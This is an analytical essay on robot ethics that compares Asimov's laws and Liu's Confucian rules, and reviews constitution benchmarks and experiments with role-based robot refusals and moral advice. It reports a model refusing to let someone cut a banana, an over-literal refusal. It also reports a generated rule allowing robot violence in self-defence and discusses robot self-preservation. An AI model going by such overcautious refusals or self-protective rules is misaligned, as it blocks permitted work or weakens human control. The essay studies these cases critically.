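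Asimov's laws can also conflict with one another. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells the plot of his story "Runaround", in which a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch fuel from a pool on Mercury but senses danger there. The Second Law pushes it toward the pool and the Third Law pushes it away, so it runs in circles until a man deliberately puts himself in danger and the First Law takes over. If Speedy had followed the ranking strictly, it would have gone for the fuel, because orders come before its own safety. In the story, the laws work more like competing pressures, which can balance. A robot that weighed Liu's rules against one another, as her flexibility rule seems to invite, could get stuck in the same way.

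The Zeroth Law, which puts humanity ahead of any individual, could break some deadlocks, but Liu thinks it makes matters worse. She argues that if a few people carried a virus that could wipe out the human species, the robot would have to kill them. This goes a little too far, since the First Law would still require the robot to spare the carriers if it could quarantine them. Her broader objection is stronger. "Humanity" is an abstraction that people have used to justify eugenics and ethnic cleansing, and a robot that may harm individuals for its sake would only have to predict a serious enough threat to do so. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) applies the law outside fiction, with prompts that instruct a language model to follow all four laws, putting humanity before individuals, and to grade answers by whether they violate any of them.

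### The robot that dithered

Liu supports her criticism with an experiment that Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu published in 2014. They built an "A-robot", named after Asimov, and used "H-robots" to stand in for people. On its own, the A-robot avoided a hole in the ground every time. When one H-robot was heading for the hole, the A-robot rescued it. But when two H-robots were in danger, according to the report that Liu cites, the A-robot dithered in almost half the trials and let both fall in.

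The robot failure that Liu uses as an argument against Asimov is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers didn't set out to program his laws. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, says they wanted to test a "consequence engine" and ended up with a robot that appeared to follow the First and Third Laws. The engine simulates each action the robot could take and estimates what would happen. In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield calls this consequentialist ethics and adds that it is much harder to see how to build a robot with virtue ethics, which is Liu's approach.

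The A-robot's problem was also simpler than a moral dilemma. Rescuing one H-robot didn't injure the other, so the A-robot only had to pick one, even at random, and keep going. Liu concludes that robots need extra rules for choosing in a dilemma, but her own rules don't include the one this robot needed. A Confucian lifeguard robot with two swimmers in trouble has a duty to save both, and it could hesitate for just as long. The non-imposition rule doesn't help, since the robot isn't inflicting anything on either swimmer, and neither does the flexibility rule. A better remedy would be to have the robot stick to its first choice unless something important changes.

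### The trolley and the footbridge

Liu's two test cases come from moral philosophy. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who can't get off the track. The robot can pull a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the robot is a safety inspector on a bridge above the track, next to a heavy man. If it pushes him off, his body will stop the trolley and the five will live. The cases bring out differences between the codes, though Wu Tongli complained that such cases leave out too much.

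Liu's first Kantian rule lets a robot choose only an option that could in principle be a universal law for other robots. The second forbids it to treat humanity simply as a means. Her utilitarian rule requires it to choose whatever produces the most benefit, or prevents the greater harm, for everyone involved. Liu doesn't say what the utilitarian robot would do in the two cases, but its choices follow directly from the rule.

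| Code | Trolley | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov's laws | forbid both pulling the lever and doing nothing | forbid both pushing the man and doing nothing |
| Kantian rules | robot probably can't decide | robot doesn't push |
| Utilitarian rule | robot pulls the lever | robot pushes |
| Confucian rules | robot pulls the lever only if it is the driver or a railway supervisor | robot never pushes |

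The Kantian robot's paralysis results partly from how Liu applies Kant. Kant tested the maxim, the principle on which a person acts. Liu instead tests the option, which she thinks a robot couldn't judge without human intuition or a huge databank. But "steer a runaway vehicle to where it will kill fewest people" is easy to imagine as a law for all robots. The ban on using people as means doesn't rule it out either, because the person on the other track isn't a means of saving the five, who would be just as safe if he weren't there. Pushing the man off the footbridge, by contrast, would use him only as an obstacle. A more careful Kantian robot could therefore pull the lever and refuse to push, as Liu says people typically do. That makes it a more serious rival than it appears in her comparison.

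### How Liu reaches her verdicts

Liu isn't consistent about which railway jobs give a robot the duty to pull the lever. In one sentence of the 2023 chapter, the jobs are driver and "railroad worker", and in another they are driver and railway supervisor. In the 2017 version, as 侯 summarises it, they are driver and conductor. A robot that sells tickets is a railroad worker but not a supervisor, so it would have a duty to save the five people under the chapter's first description but not its second.

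Liu argues that a robot merely passing by should not pull the lever, because it has no role on the railway and so no duty to act under the role rule, and the non-imposition rule then makes it prefer inaction. But somebody dies whatever the robot does, and most people presumably rank being killed by a trolley at or near the bottom of their preferences. The scale of preferences therefore can't favor doing nothing. If anything, it favors pulling the lever, because one person would die instead of five.

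To reach Liu's verdict, the robot has to count the death it would cause and ignore the five it would allow. The wording of the rule supports this a little, since it is about what a robot inflicts. But a person's preferences don't distinguish between causing and allowing a death, because the man on the other track would die whether the robot diverted the trolley or it rolled there by itself. Liu has to add this distinction, and does when she writes that we would want robots to choose inaction over action "when both would lead to harm". Her verdict depends mostly on that separate moral premise.

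There is a better defence of the difference between a driver and a passer-by. Philippa Foot's original 1967 example was about a driver, who is already in charge of the trolley and so kills five people if he steers straight on and one if he turns. A passer-by who does nothing kills nobody. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the passer-by's version famous, eventually decided in 2008 that he should not pull the lever. She argued that most of us would not give up our own lives to save the five, so we have no business making the man on the other track give up his. This is very close to *shu*, and Liu could have used it. A robot might not mind being destroyed, so people would have to make the comparison on its behalf.

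Liu is firmer about the footbridge case. According to 侯, the 2017 version held that pushing the man would violate all three rules. Pushing him certainly does to him what he least wants, but it is harder to see how it violates the assistance rule, since nobody has asked the robot for help.

### What most people would choose

Liu writes that her robot's decision would differ from the intuitive choice of most humans, whereas 侯 says most people could accept the same verdicts. Most people could accept the verdict about the driver, as 侯 says, but the one about the passer-by would differ from most people's intuitive choice, as Liu says.

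In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 people what a man should do in three versions of the trolley problem. In the version where he can divert the trolley, he is standing by the tracks, like Liu's passer-by. Averaged across the countries, 81% thought he should divert the trolley, and 51% thought he should push the man off the footbridge. The participants were volunteers on a popular website, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone, but the order of support for the three actions was the same in every country.

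The remaining version falls between the other two. The man on the other track is the only thing that will stop the trolley from killing the five. On average, 72% would still divert it. Liu doesn't discuss this case. Her robot driver would presumably pull the lever because that causes the least harm, but it would be using the man's body just as a robot that pushed him off a bridge would. She would need to explain why a driver may do this and a safety inspector may not.

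Participants in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice one person than Americans were. This does not clearly support a Confucian verdict, because Awad and colleagues also found large differences within Asia. They found that people were less willing to accept the sacrifice in countries where it is hard to replace old friends with new ones. Earlier research had found that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, and Awad and colleagues suggest that this does more harm where relationships are for life.

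People apparently judge robots differently from humans, so a robot that left the lever alone might not earn their trust. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three studies in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save four. Participants blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for making the sacrifice, but blamed a human more for making it. Liu's passer-by robot would therefore make the choice that drew more blame for robots. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments that led to a similar conclusion, that people judge machines by outcomes and other people more by their intentions.

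None of this proves that the robot should pull the lever, and Liu wants robots to be morally better than we are. But she can't easily dismiss public opinion here, because one of her objections to utilitarian cars was that buyers didn't want them.

There is a practical argument for her verdict. In the story, the robot knows that five people will die, but a real delivery robot beside a railway might misjudge the trolley's speed or fail to notice the five already stepping off the track. If it pulls the lever by mistake, it kills someone who was in no danger. With millions of robots on the streets, a rule that keeps them away from other people's levers could easily save more lives than it loses. This argument depends on robots judging emergencies poorly, so it would weaken as they improved.

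### Obedience, harm and self-preservation

Liu's rules and Asimov's laws are similar in form but quite different in content. Both are short lists with exception clauses, and both rank rules by priority, although Liu ranks only some of hers.

| | Asimov's laws | Liu's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Highest priority | people's safety | the assigned role |
| Orders | obey any human, unless someone would come to harm | no general duty to obey |
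| Harm done by the robot | forbidden | graded, and the worst forbidden if there is another option |
| Harm the robot could prevent | must prevent it | no duty unless its role requires it |
| Wrongdoing that injures nobody | no rule | must refuse to help |
| The robot's own safety | must protect itself, as the lowest priority | no rule |

Suppose a burglar walks into an empty house and tells the home robot to carry the television out to his van. Asimov's robot has to obey, because the order comes from a human being and nobody will be injured. If he then tells it to smash itself, it has to do that too, since the Second Law (obedience) outranks the Third (self-preservation). Liu's robot has no reason to obey either order, because its role is to look after the household and it must refuse to help with wrongdoing. This is probably the biggest improvement on Asimov for a robot that strangers can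 talk to.

Liu's rules also have the advantage of grading harms. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a robot surgeon strictly following the First Law might refuse to perform a life-saving operation because it would have to cut the patient. Liu's robot could operate, since people would much rather be cut than die.

Asimov's robot does better when a stranger needs help. It would have to save the child at the well, whatever its job, while Liu's delivery robot might not stop. But the duty to prevent harm has no obvious limit. A robot that may never let a human come to harm through inaction would have to take away its owner's cigarettes and stop her climbing mountains. Giving robots a short list of emergency duties would avoid both problems.

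Liu has no rule of self-preservation, which seems wise in a machine that people may need to switch off. But the preference function she borrows from Putnam gives damage to the robot a disvalue too, and she doesn't say how this compares with harm to people. A robot that rated a crack in its casing as worse than a bruise might step aside and let a falling shelf hit its owner's arm. The non-imposition rule wouldn't prevent this, because the robot didn't push the shelf and a bruise is far from the worst thing that can happen to a person. Asimov avoided the problem by ranking the robot's safety last. Designers who use Liu's rules should do the same by giving any damage to the robot a smaller disvalue than even a minor injury to a person.

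### Rules for the people who use robots

Asimov's laws and Liu's rules all tell the robot what to do. In 2009, two American researchers proposed three alternative laws, the first of which applies to people. It forbids them to deploy a robot unless the people and the machine, as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The researchers thought Asimov was wrong to place responsibility on the robot. In law a robot is a product, so after an accident investigators look for the person who built it badly, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it. Robots of the time also couldn't reliably recognise a human being, so it was hard to guarantee that they would never injure one.

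The second alternative law requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. Liu's role rule is similar, but it considers only the robot's own role. Under the alternative law, if someone without the necessary authority gives an order, for instance, the robot might politely ask for a superior to confirm it. A hospital robot would take instructions about medicine from a nurse but not from a visitor. Liu's rule gives the same result only if the robot's job description includes this distinction.

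Together, these two laws are more Confucian than Liu's rules in one respect. Liu's rules leave out the ruler's duty in *Analects* 3.19, while the 2009 proposal includes an equivalent duty for whoever puts the robot to work. Liu could add this duty without changing any of her seven rules, and a manufacturer that gave a robot an immoral role would then be breaking the code itself.

The last of the alternative laws lets a robot protect itself, provided that control passes smoothly to other agents when necessary. Liu's rules include nothing like this, and a Confucian care robot could need it quite often. If its battery is failing while it lifts a patient out of bed, it ought to call a nurse and hold the patient steady until the nurse takes over. Loyalty to the role doesn't clearly include an orderly handover, though Liu could have cited Ziwen, who always briefed his successor, as an excellent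 precedent for one.

### Written constitutions for robots

In 2009, roboticists could object that Asimov's laws were written in English and that nobody knew how to program that. Language models have removed this obstacle, because an engineer can now put a written constitution before each request to the model that controls a robot. Liu's seven rules, which would fit on a single page, could serve as one.

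Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much this helps using their ASIMOV Benchmark, a collection of situations with instructions that a robot or person might follow. Some came from photographs of homes and offices that an image generator had made more dangerous, for example by adding a small child or a chainsaw. Others came from reports of injuries at American hospitals, or from invented dilemmas. People voted on whether an instruction was undesirable. The researchers then asked a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whether the instruction violated its constitution, and counted how often its answers matched the votes.

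The researchers also repeated the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution strictly, to imitate a model that somebody had corrupted. The table shows how often the model agreed with people under a few of the 339 constitutions they compared.

| Constitution | Normal model | Corrupted model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
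| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten automatic amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

With a normal model, the constitution made little difference. "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, better than Asimov's laws, so the model was evidently relying on what it had already learned about right and wrong. The corrupted model did far better with a constitution than without one, but the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit. Without a constitution, the researchers had to ask the model whether the instruction was undesirable, which is the judgement they had just told it to reverse.

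Long and specific constitutions protected the corrupted model best. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" means the same thing whether or not the model is corrupted. A short constitution built around the idea of a good person, amended once, scored 88.8% with the normal model but only 61.3% with the corrupted one. This constitution is the closest in the comparison to virtue ethics, so its results suggest how Liu's rules might perform. A model with sound values would probably interpret "trustworthy", "humble" and "most appropriate" sensibly, while a corrupted one could invert their meaning. Her role rule might be more reliable if the job description were detailed. This is only a guess, but an engineer could test it on the same benchmark.

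To make the automatic amendments, a language model invented a situation in which a rule gave a bad result, then rewrote the rule to deal with it. In the surgery example, this added a clause to the First Law about minimising harm. The clause lets the surgeon operate, but taken literally it would also have a robot push the man off the footbridge. Amendments improved many of the constitutions but made the Three Laws worse on the main benchmark. On a much smaller test, with seven situations in which attackers had hijacked a self-driving car, amendments raised the score of the version with the Zeroth Law from 71.4% to 100%.

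The science-fiction rules came from a companion project, *SciFi-Benchmark*, in which Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a model to recall decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and to write rules that would have prevented the bad ones. The decisions in the stories matched what people wanted only 21.2% of the time. On a set of 264 answers that people had labelled, a modern model matched it 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with the best one. One of the raw rules, which the model derived from *R.U.R.*, allowed robots to use violence against humans in immediate self-defence, which even Asimov's Third Law would forbid.

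Some of the generated rules resemble Liu's. A rule against following unethical orders, even from an authority figure, ranks high on one of the science-fiction lists and is much like the robot's duty to refuse under Liu's rules. But a list generated from images puts other people's safety and well-being before completing the robot's own goals. Liu puts the role first, so a robot following her rules would behave the same way only if its job description included other people's safety.

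Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend any one constitution for all robots. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever a person comes near, while a hospital needs robots that work beside people. This fits Liu's idea of giving each robot a specific role, and it suggests keeping the role rule general and letting each workplace write the details. Sermanet and colleagues also want people to review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it, which would give the reviewers a chance to catch an immoral role.

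Even specific rules need interpretation. During a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution included a rule to protect fragile items. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares such rules to laws, which courts have always found hard to apply to new circumstances, and uses the example of GPT-4 running an elevator under Asimov's Three Laws. Liu's rules would require more interpretation, because GPT-4 would have to work out whether a passenger might get hurt on the way to the ninth floor, as the First Law requires, and also whether she is going there to do something wrong, as the assistance rule requires.

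## Designs built on roles, and the experiments that tested them

Liu gives a robot the same rules whoever it is dealing with. Zhu and colleagues start from the robot's relationships, because they think it has different duties to an owner, a student and a friend. They follow the philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, who interpret Confucian ethics as role ethics. In this view, we are born into a web of relationships and become good by living our roles well, as when a father learns to be a good father from dealing with his daughter rather than from books.

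A competent robot, according to Zhu and colleagues, acts well in its own roles and also helps the people around it to cultivate themselves. They want designers to ask what kind of person a user is becoming through daily contact with the robot. They compare the robot to a friend and cite *Analects* 1.8, where Confucius advises against accepting friends who are not one's equals. People should therefore look for robots that can make them better. (Taken literally, the passage would also have a morally excellent robot turn most of us down.)

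How well a robot can do this also depends on its relationship with the person. One of their examples is a politeness feature for Amazon's assistant Alexa that, as they describe it, makes Alexa respond only to people who speak politely. A girl might learn something when her father ignores a rude request but nothing when a stranger does, so the feature's effect depends on her relationship with Alexa.

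### The relationships a robot can have

Early Confucians recognised five central relationships: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger siblings, ruler and minister, and friends. Williams and colleagues think only friendship clearly carries over to robots. Their own list consists of owner and "ownee", supervisor and subordinate, adept and novice (such as a robot tutor and a child), teammates, and friends. Designers can add others for particular jobs.

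A robot's duties come from the relationships its designers choose for it. In Confucian ethics, someone who sees a friend about to do wrong has a duty to object. A robot designed as its owner's friend therefore has to speak up, while one designed only as property may not have to. A manufacturer that didn't want its robots to criticise customers could leave friendship out of the robots' roles.

A robot can also have two relationships with the same person. An elderly woman might be both her care robot's owner and its friend. If she stops taking her pills and tells the robot to keep this from her daughter, an obedient possession would keep quiet, but a friend would at least argue with her. The list doesn't specify which relationship takes priority.

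### From a role to a refusal

In *The Confucian Matador*, Williams and colleagues describe three ways to use Confucian ethics in a robot. Designers can build it into how the robot reasons, put it into what the robot says, or use it to judge how the robot acts. They recommend Liu's original rules only for judging a finished robot's conduct, because they think such rules would be as ambiguous and as hard to compute as Asimov's laws if used as instructions for a machine.

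For reasoning, they propose storing norms that belong to particular roles. Each norm has the form:

relationship and context ⇒ action

For example, if X is a police officer on duty and Y is a driver who is speeding, X can give Y a ticket. Each part of the norm has a lower and an upper probability, since a robot can rarely be certain who people are or what they are doing. The robot can also infer relationships from other facts. For instance, if X teaches a course that Y is enrolled in, X is Y's teacher.

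In 2022, Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, presented a working system based on this idea. The robot stores a map of the relationships between the people and robots it knows, along with a set of norms that mark actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. One of the norms is for a robot teacher:

the student is taking an exam, and the robot is the student's teacher ⇒ forbidden: the robot gives the student an answer

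Suppose a student called Jesse asks the robot for the answer to question 7. The robot searches its norms for any that forbid giving the answer. It then checks its stored facts to see whether Jesse is its student and is taking an exam. If both are true, it refuses and uses a template to explain why. It can say only that it can't give the answer, or it can also mention the exam, its role as a teacher, or both.

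This makes a role far more definite than Liu's role rule does, because designers must write out what the role forbids. Engineers can also trace each refusal to a particular norm. But the robot can only recognise actions that somebody has listed. If Jesse asks for a hint that gives away most of the answer, the search may find nothing, and the robot will then help. Wen and colleagues also worry that the stored norms could be incomplete or inconsistent, or represent only the values of people in power.

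Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021) acknowledge in *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots* that a community may even approve of a bad role. They compare Confucian role ethics with Western versions, some of which include a safeguard against such roles. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus placed our universal role as rational human beings above local ones such as teacher or sibling. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, thinks people should adopt only roles that are compatible with Kant's moral law. Designers could borrow from Epictetus by giving every robot a basic role, such as member of the community, with norms against torture and fraud. This would be easy to add to the 2022 system, because a single matching prohibition is enough to make the robot refuse. It would also exclude the robot torturer, which Liu's role rule, as worded, does not.

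### Why a robot might rebuke people

A robot that doesn't object to wrongdoing may encourage it. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot only asked people to clarify an ambiguous and unethical command. People wrongly inferred that the robot was willing to carry it out, and afterwards considered the action more permissible.

The group's 2020 paper on "blame-laden moral rebukes" therefore defended robots that tell people off. Zhu and colleagues had already made part of this case in their 2019 paper, arguing that a robot in a relationship like friendship shares responsibility for the other person's moral development. Being a good companion can then matter more than being polite. But they argue that a rebuke has to suit the robot's role, the trust between it and the person, and what it knows of that person's character. A robot that has lived with a family for ten years might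 say things that a delivery robot should not say to a stranger.

The wording of a robot's refusal matters too. A robot told to fetch an unattended wallet could reply that stealing is wrong, or that the wallet belongs to its friend Sean and a good friend wouldn't take it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a question, such as "Would a good friend do this?", may encourage people to reflect. A rebuke shows more commitment to the role and probably provokes a stronger emotional reaction. Confucian ethics values both reflection and commitment, so designers have to decide which to prioritize.

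Rebukes can also damage the relationship they depend on. Williams and colleagues point out that a moral correction threatens people's autonomy. People may resent it if they think the manufacturer is speaking through the robot, though those who share the robot's values may be grateful for it.

Sometimes a robot has a practical reason to refuse a command as well as a moral one. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues describe a woman who asks a robot to bring her a coworker's backpack so that she can try to get into his computer. If the robot says only that its arms are too weak, she may think it would have helped if it could. In their 2025 experiment, they varied how wrong and how difficult a command was, from pushing an empty cup onto someone to throwing hot coffee at her, and asked participants which reply they preferred. They concluded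 that the robot should always include the moral reason.

### Gunkel and Elder on rebukes

In *Shifting Perspectives* (2020), the philosopher David Gunkel welcomed the 2020 paper. He says most researchers in robot ethics ask whether a robot has the inner properties of a moral agent, such as consciousness. The Colorado group instead asks how a talking machine affects the "moral ecology" of the people around it.

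Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh had already argued for a similar change, often called the relational turn, in which social relationships rather than inner properties determine which beings deserve moral consideration. John Danaher objected that this gives little guidance on how to treat anyone. Gunkel thinks Confucian roles can help fill that gap because they come with expectations about conduct.

Gunkel also offers the group a rebuke of his own, in the spirit of Confucian friendship. Their paper had called a robot's long-term interaction with people "deep learning" and suggested that it might produce "moral knowledge" the robot could transfer to similar contexts. Gunkel points out that deep learning refers to neural networks with many layers, not to long acquaintance. He also thinks that transferable moral knowledge would bring back the general principles that role ethics was supposed to avoid.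 This second criticism seems too strong, because a good teacher who moves to a new school takes a great deal of moral knowledge with her, even if she couldn't state it as a principle.

Alexis Elder, another philosopher, discussed the group's research in a 2023 article about shame. Psychologists and philosophers writing in English mostly regard shame as destructive, while Confucians associate it with moral development. Elder sees experiments with robots as a chance to study shame without the complications of a relationship between two people. Such experiments could be informative, but a Confucian would expect a friend's rebuke to work because of the friendship. A participant who feels no shame when an unfamiliar robot criticises her might still feel it if a friend did.

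### How people judged the robot's refusals

Wen, Han and Williams showed videos of their system's refusals to 120 people online. Each participant watched a robot in four roles and heard a different kind of refusal in each: a bare refusal, one that gave the context, one that gave the role, and one that gave both. Participants rated how much they trusted the robot, how well they understood its decisions and how intelligent it seemed.

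Bare refusals generally did worst. The most useful reason to add depended on the robot's role.

| Robot's role | What someone asked it to do | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | tell its supervisor to take out the trash | mentioning the role |
| Teacher | give a student an exam answer | mentioning the exam |
| Teammate | fetch a toolbox that a teammate was using | mentioning either |
| Friend | hide a meeting from a friend | either, but only for understanding |

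Some of these differences probably come from how the particular sentences were worded. The subordinate robot's contextual reason was that it was in the workplace, which hardly explains why it couldn't speak to Riley about the trash. The refusal made sense only once viewers learned that Riley was its supervisor.

The exam is more of a problem for role ethics. Wen and colleagues point out that if a robot refuses because it is the student's teacher, people may infer that somebody who wasn't the teacher could hand over the answer. The reply about Sean's wallet has the same fault, because stealing from a stranger is also wrong. When an action is wrong whatever the robot's role, citing the role can mislead. The study also found no sign that mentioning the role made the robot seem more ethical than mentioning the context did, so it supports giving reasons but not Confucian reasons in particular.

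The study measured people's opinions of the robot, not whether it behaved well. A robot that refused a reasonable request might get good ratings if it explained itself fluently. The group's experiments on moral advice have the same limitation, because the robot recited lines the researchers had written and the participants made all the moral choices. To test the robot's own conduct, researchers could give it several hundred new requests and count how often it refused the ones it should.

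### Advice against cheating

In *Robots as Moral Advisors* (2021), Kim, Wen and colleagues tested whether a robot could persuade people not to cheat. They recruited 240 American online workers and analysed the results of 199. The participants rolled a virtual die in private and reported the number. Reporting a one earned 10 cents, and each higher number earned 20 cents more than the last, up to 90 cents for a five. A six earned nothing. The robot told everyone that the more they claimed, the less would be left for the next participant.

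Some participants then heard the robot give one sentence of moral advice in a video, while a control group heard none. The rule-based advice was that cheating to maximise the bonus is "morally wrong behavior". The advice based on virtue ethics was that it "will make you a cheater". The Confucian advice was that a good member of the workers' community would not cheat at the expense of other workers. If everyone had reported honestly, about 17% of each group should have claimed a five and about 17% a six.

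| Advice | Participants | Claimed a five (90 cents) | Claimed a six (nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 35% | 10% |
| Rule | 53 | 38% | 6% |
| Virtue | 48 | 48% | 4% |
| Role | 47 | 43% | 4% |

All four groups claimed too many fives, so none of the advice prevented cheating. The people who heard the rule claimed slightly more fives than the control group, which heard no advice, though Kim and colleagues saw preliminary evidence in the rule's favor. The virtue and role groups claimed more still, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Participants with a more collectivist outlook did not respond better to the role advice, although the researchers had expected them to.

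The experiment may have given the Confucian advice little chance to help, because every participant had already heard that cheating would take money from the next worker, and the role advice added little to that.

The group later repeated the game with 663 people and recorded their actual rolls, which let it identify individual cheats. This time, either a robot or a human gave the advice. When a human gave the role advice, the odds of cheating were about 62% lower than with no advice. None of the robot's advice had a detectable effect. This suggests that the Confucian wording can work but people don't take it from a robot. But the human result was only just statistically significant, and the researchers analysed the two kinds of adviser separately, so they didn't directly test whether the human was more persuasive.

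Another experiment gives some support to the idea that robots lack moral authority. For *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) recruited 555 people to read about a repairman who could divert a runaway train to save four miners but kill one other person. He asked either a human or a robot assistant for advice. Of the 370 people who read about a robot, 39% rejected the idea of blaming it, and people who hold that view may also not accept blame from a robot. Among the participants who remained in the analysis, the human's moral trustworthiness was rated 4.5 on average and the robot's 3.7, on a scale from 0 to 7.

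### Advice about doing a job well

The group also tested role-based advice on a less dramatic duty, doing paid work carefully. In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies*, Wen, Kim and colleagues ran four online experiments with 316 participants in total. People counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in a description of a hatter's trade, then did the same for a cooper's. Between the two tasks, a robot on video either thanked them and moved on or added a reminder. It told them either that accepting payment obliged them to provide good data, which was the norm-based reminder, or that a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing good data, which was the role-based one.

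The experiments differed in when participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to work. The researchers expected the norm wording to do better in such a short session, but only the role wording had an effect, and only in two of the experiments. In one, with 105 participants, people who heard the role wording became more accurate when they completed the questionnaire before the second counting task. The data were about 15 times as likely if the reminders made a difference as if they did not. In the other, with 48 participants, people who heard the role wording felt more positive about working attentively when they did the second task before the questionnaire. The data in that experiment were only about three times as likely if the reminders made a difference as if they did not.

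Wen and colleagues interpret these results through the Confucian idea that moral growth requires both reflection and practice. They think the questionnaire gave people a chance to reflect and the second task let them practice. A simpler explanation for the gain in accuracy is that the questionnaire may just have repeated the role reminder's message, since both repeatedly mentioned being paid to do a job. The results could also be due to chance. The researchers made sixteen comparisons of this kind across the four experiments, and only these two favored an effect. They acknowledge that some findings may be false positives.

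They also warn that companies could use persuasive robots to make people overwork. Role-based advice seems especially open to this misuse because it presents the employer's interests as the employee's own moral duty. In *Analects* 3.19, the ruler also has duties to his ministers, so a Confucian robot that reminded workers to be diligent should also remind their employer to pay them properly.

### Giving away lottery tickets

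The most encouraging result comes from a laboratory experiment on charity. In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice* (2023), Kim, Wen and colleagues analysed the choices of 61 students at George Mason University in Virginia. Each student spent about 15 minutes copying invoices into a computer and received nine tickets in a lottery for $50 gift cards. A robot in the room then described a fund for students in difficulty and encouraged the participant to donate some of the tickets.

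The robot told half the students that morality requires everyone to help people in need. It told the others that they belonged to the university's community, that a friend might need help, and that a responsible friend would donate. It then lowered its head and went into rest mode so that the students could decide in private. The median donation was four tickets after the rule-based advice and seven after the role-based advice.

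The difference is large, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the direction they predicted, and got a p-value of .048. A two-tailed test would have given about .10, which most researchers would not call significant. The experiment also lacked a comparison group that received no advice, so the role wording may have raised donations or the rule wording may have lowered them.

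Unexpectedly, students who heard the rule wording tended to give fewer tickets the closer they felt to their fellow students, with a correlation of −0.61. Students who heard the role-based advice showed no such pattern. Kim and colleagues speculate that the rule may have put some students off, and that these students then reported feeling close to the others to make up for giving less.

The role-based advice also had the advantage of asking students to help people like themselves. If they had been choosing between their own university's fund and one for strangers, the same advice might have made them less generous to the strangers. Kim and colleagues recognize this danger, which is serious for role ethics because a robot that appeals to people's relationships will tend to favor those who already have friends.

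### Role obligations instead of rights

The business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler argued in 2023 that it would be better to give robots rites than the rights some writers have proposed. Rites are the Confucian practices through which people fulfil their roles together, so robots would have role obligations as participants in a shared activity. Kim and Strudler think role obligations encourage teamwork, while rights tend to set people against one another. They think conflict between humans and robots would be especially worrying.

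Cooks in a restaurant kitchen might argue about whether a robot with rights was entitled to a break for maintenance. If the robot had a role instead, everyone would know that it passes the plates and that nobody should block its path or kick it when the kitchen is busy. Kim and Strudler do want people to treat robots with respect. They argue that because we make robots in our own image, we degrade ourselves if we treat them badly.

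The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, whom Zhu and colleagues quote, goes further and says we could regard robots as persons if they took on ethically relevant roles and duties, because in Confucianism one has to achieve personhood. Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano take nearly the opposite view in their book on living with robots. They think only a robot without a fixed purpose could have the kind of moral autonomy people have, and designers give almost every social robot a purpose.

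Kim and Strudler's proposal suits robots that feel nothing, because such robots have no interests for rights to protect. It would be less satisfactory for a robot that could suffer, because a robot with only obligations would depend on its owner choosing to treat it well. It would lack the protection that rights give people, even against those who assign their roles.

### Relational norms for chatbots

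Similar questions now arise for chatbots that act as tutors, therapists or romantic partners. In a 2025 paper on relational norms for cooperation between humans and AI, Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and many colleagues argued that how such a system should be designed and treated depends on its role. They rely mainly on the psychology of relationships and reach a conclusion close to the Colorado group's.

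Unlike a list of roles, their analysis distinguishes the functions that relationships serve, including care, hierarchy and transaction. An employer may give orders to an employee, but not the other way round, and neither expects the kind of care that a parent gives a child. These distinctions would help a designer more than the word "friend" or "teammate". The designer of a chatbot tutor, for example, could decide how much authority it should have over a pupil, and whether it should comfort her when she fails a test or only help her revise.

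Earp and colleagues also ask which human norms still make sense when one partner doesn't get tired and may not be conscious. A man who phones a friend at 3 a.m. every night will eventually hear that she needs to sleep and that he should talk to a doctor. A chatbot can listen every night for months, but the man may come to depend on it or expect the same patience from people. A designer who copied the norms of friendship would miss these risks, because human friends have never needed a norm against being endlessly available.

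### Which virtues these designs contain

All these proposals include something like loyalty in Liu's sense, because the machine is meant to be faithful to a role. The group's defence of rebukes also includes the older sense of *zhong* as frank advice. In *Analects* 12.23, Confucius tells Zigong to advise his friends with *zhong* and guide them well, but to stop if they won't listen. A robot that objects to a friend's plan follows the first part of this advice. The published system for refusing commands has nothing that makes the robot stop when the person won't listen, though people would soon tire of a robot that kept repeating the same rebuke.

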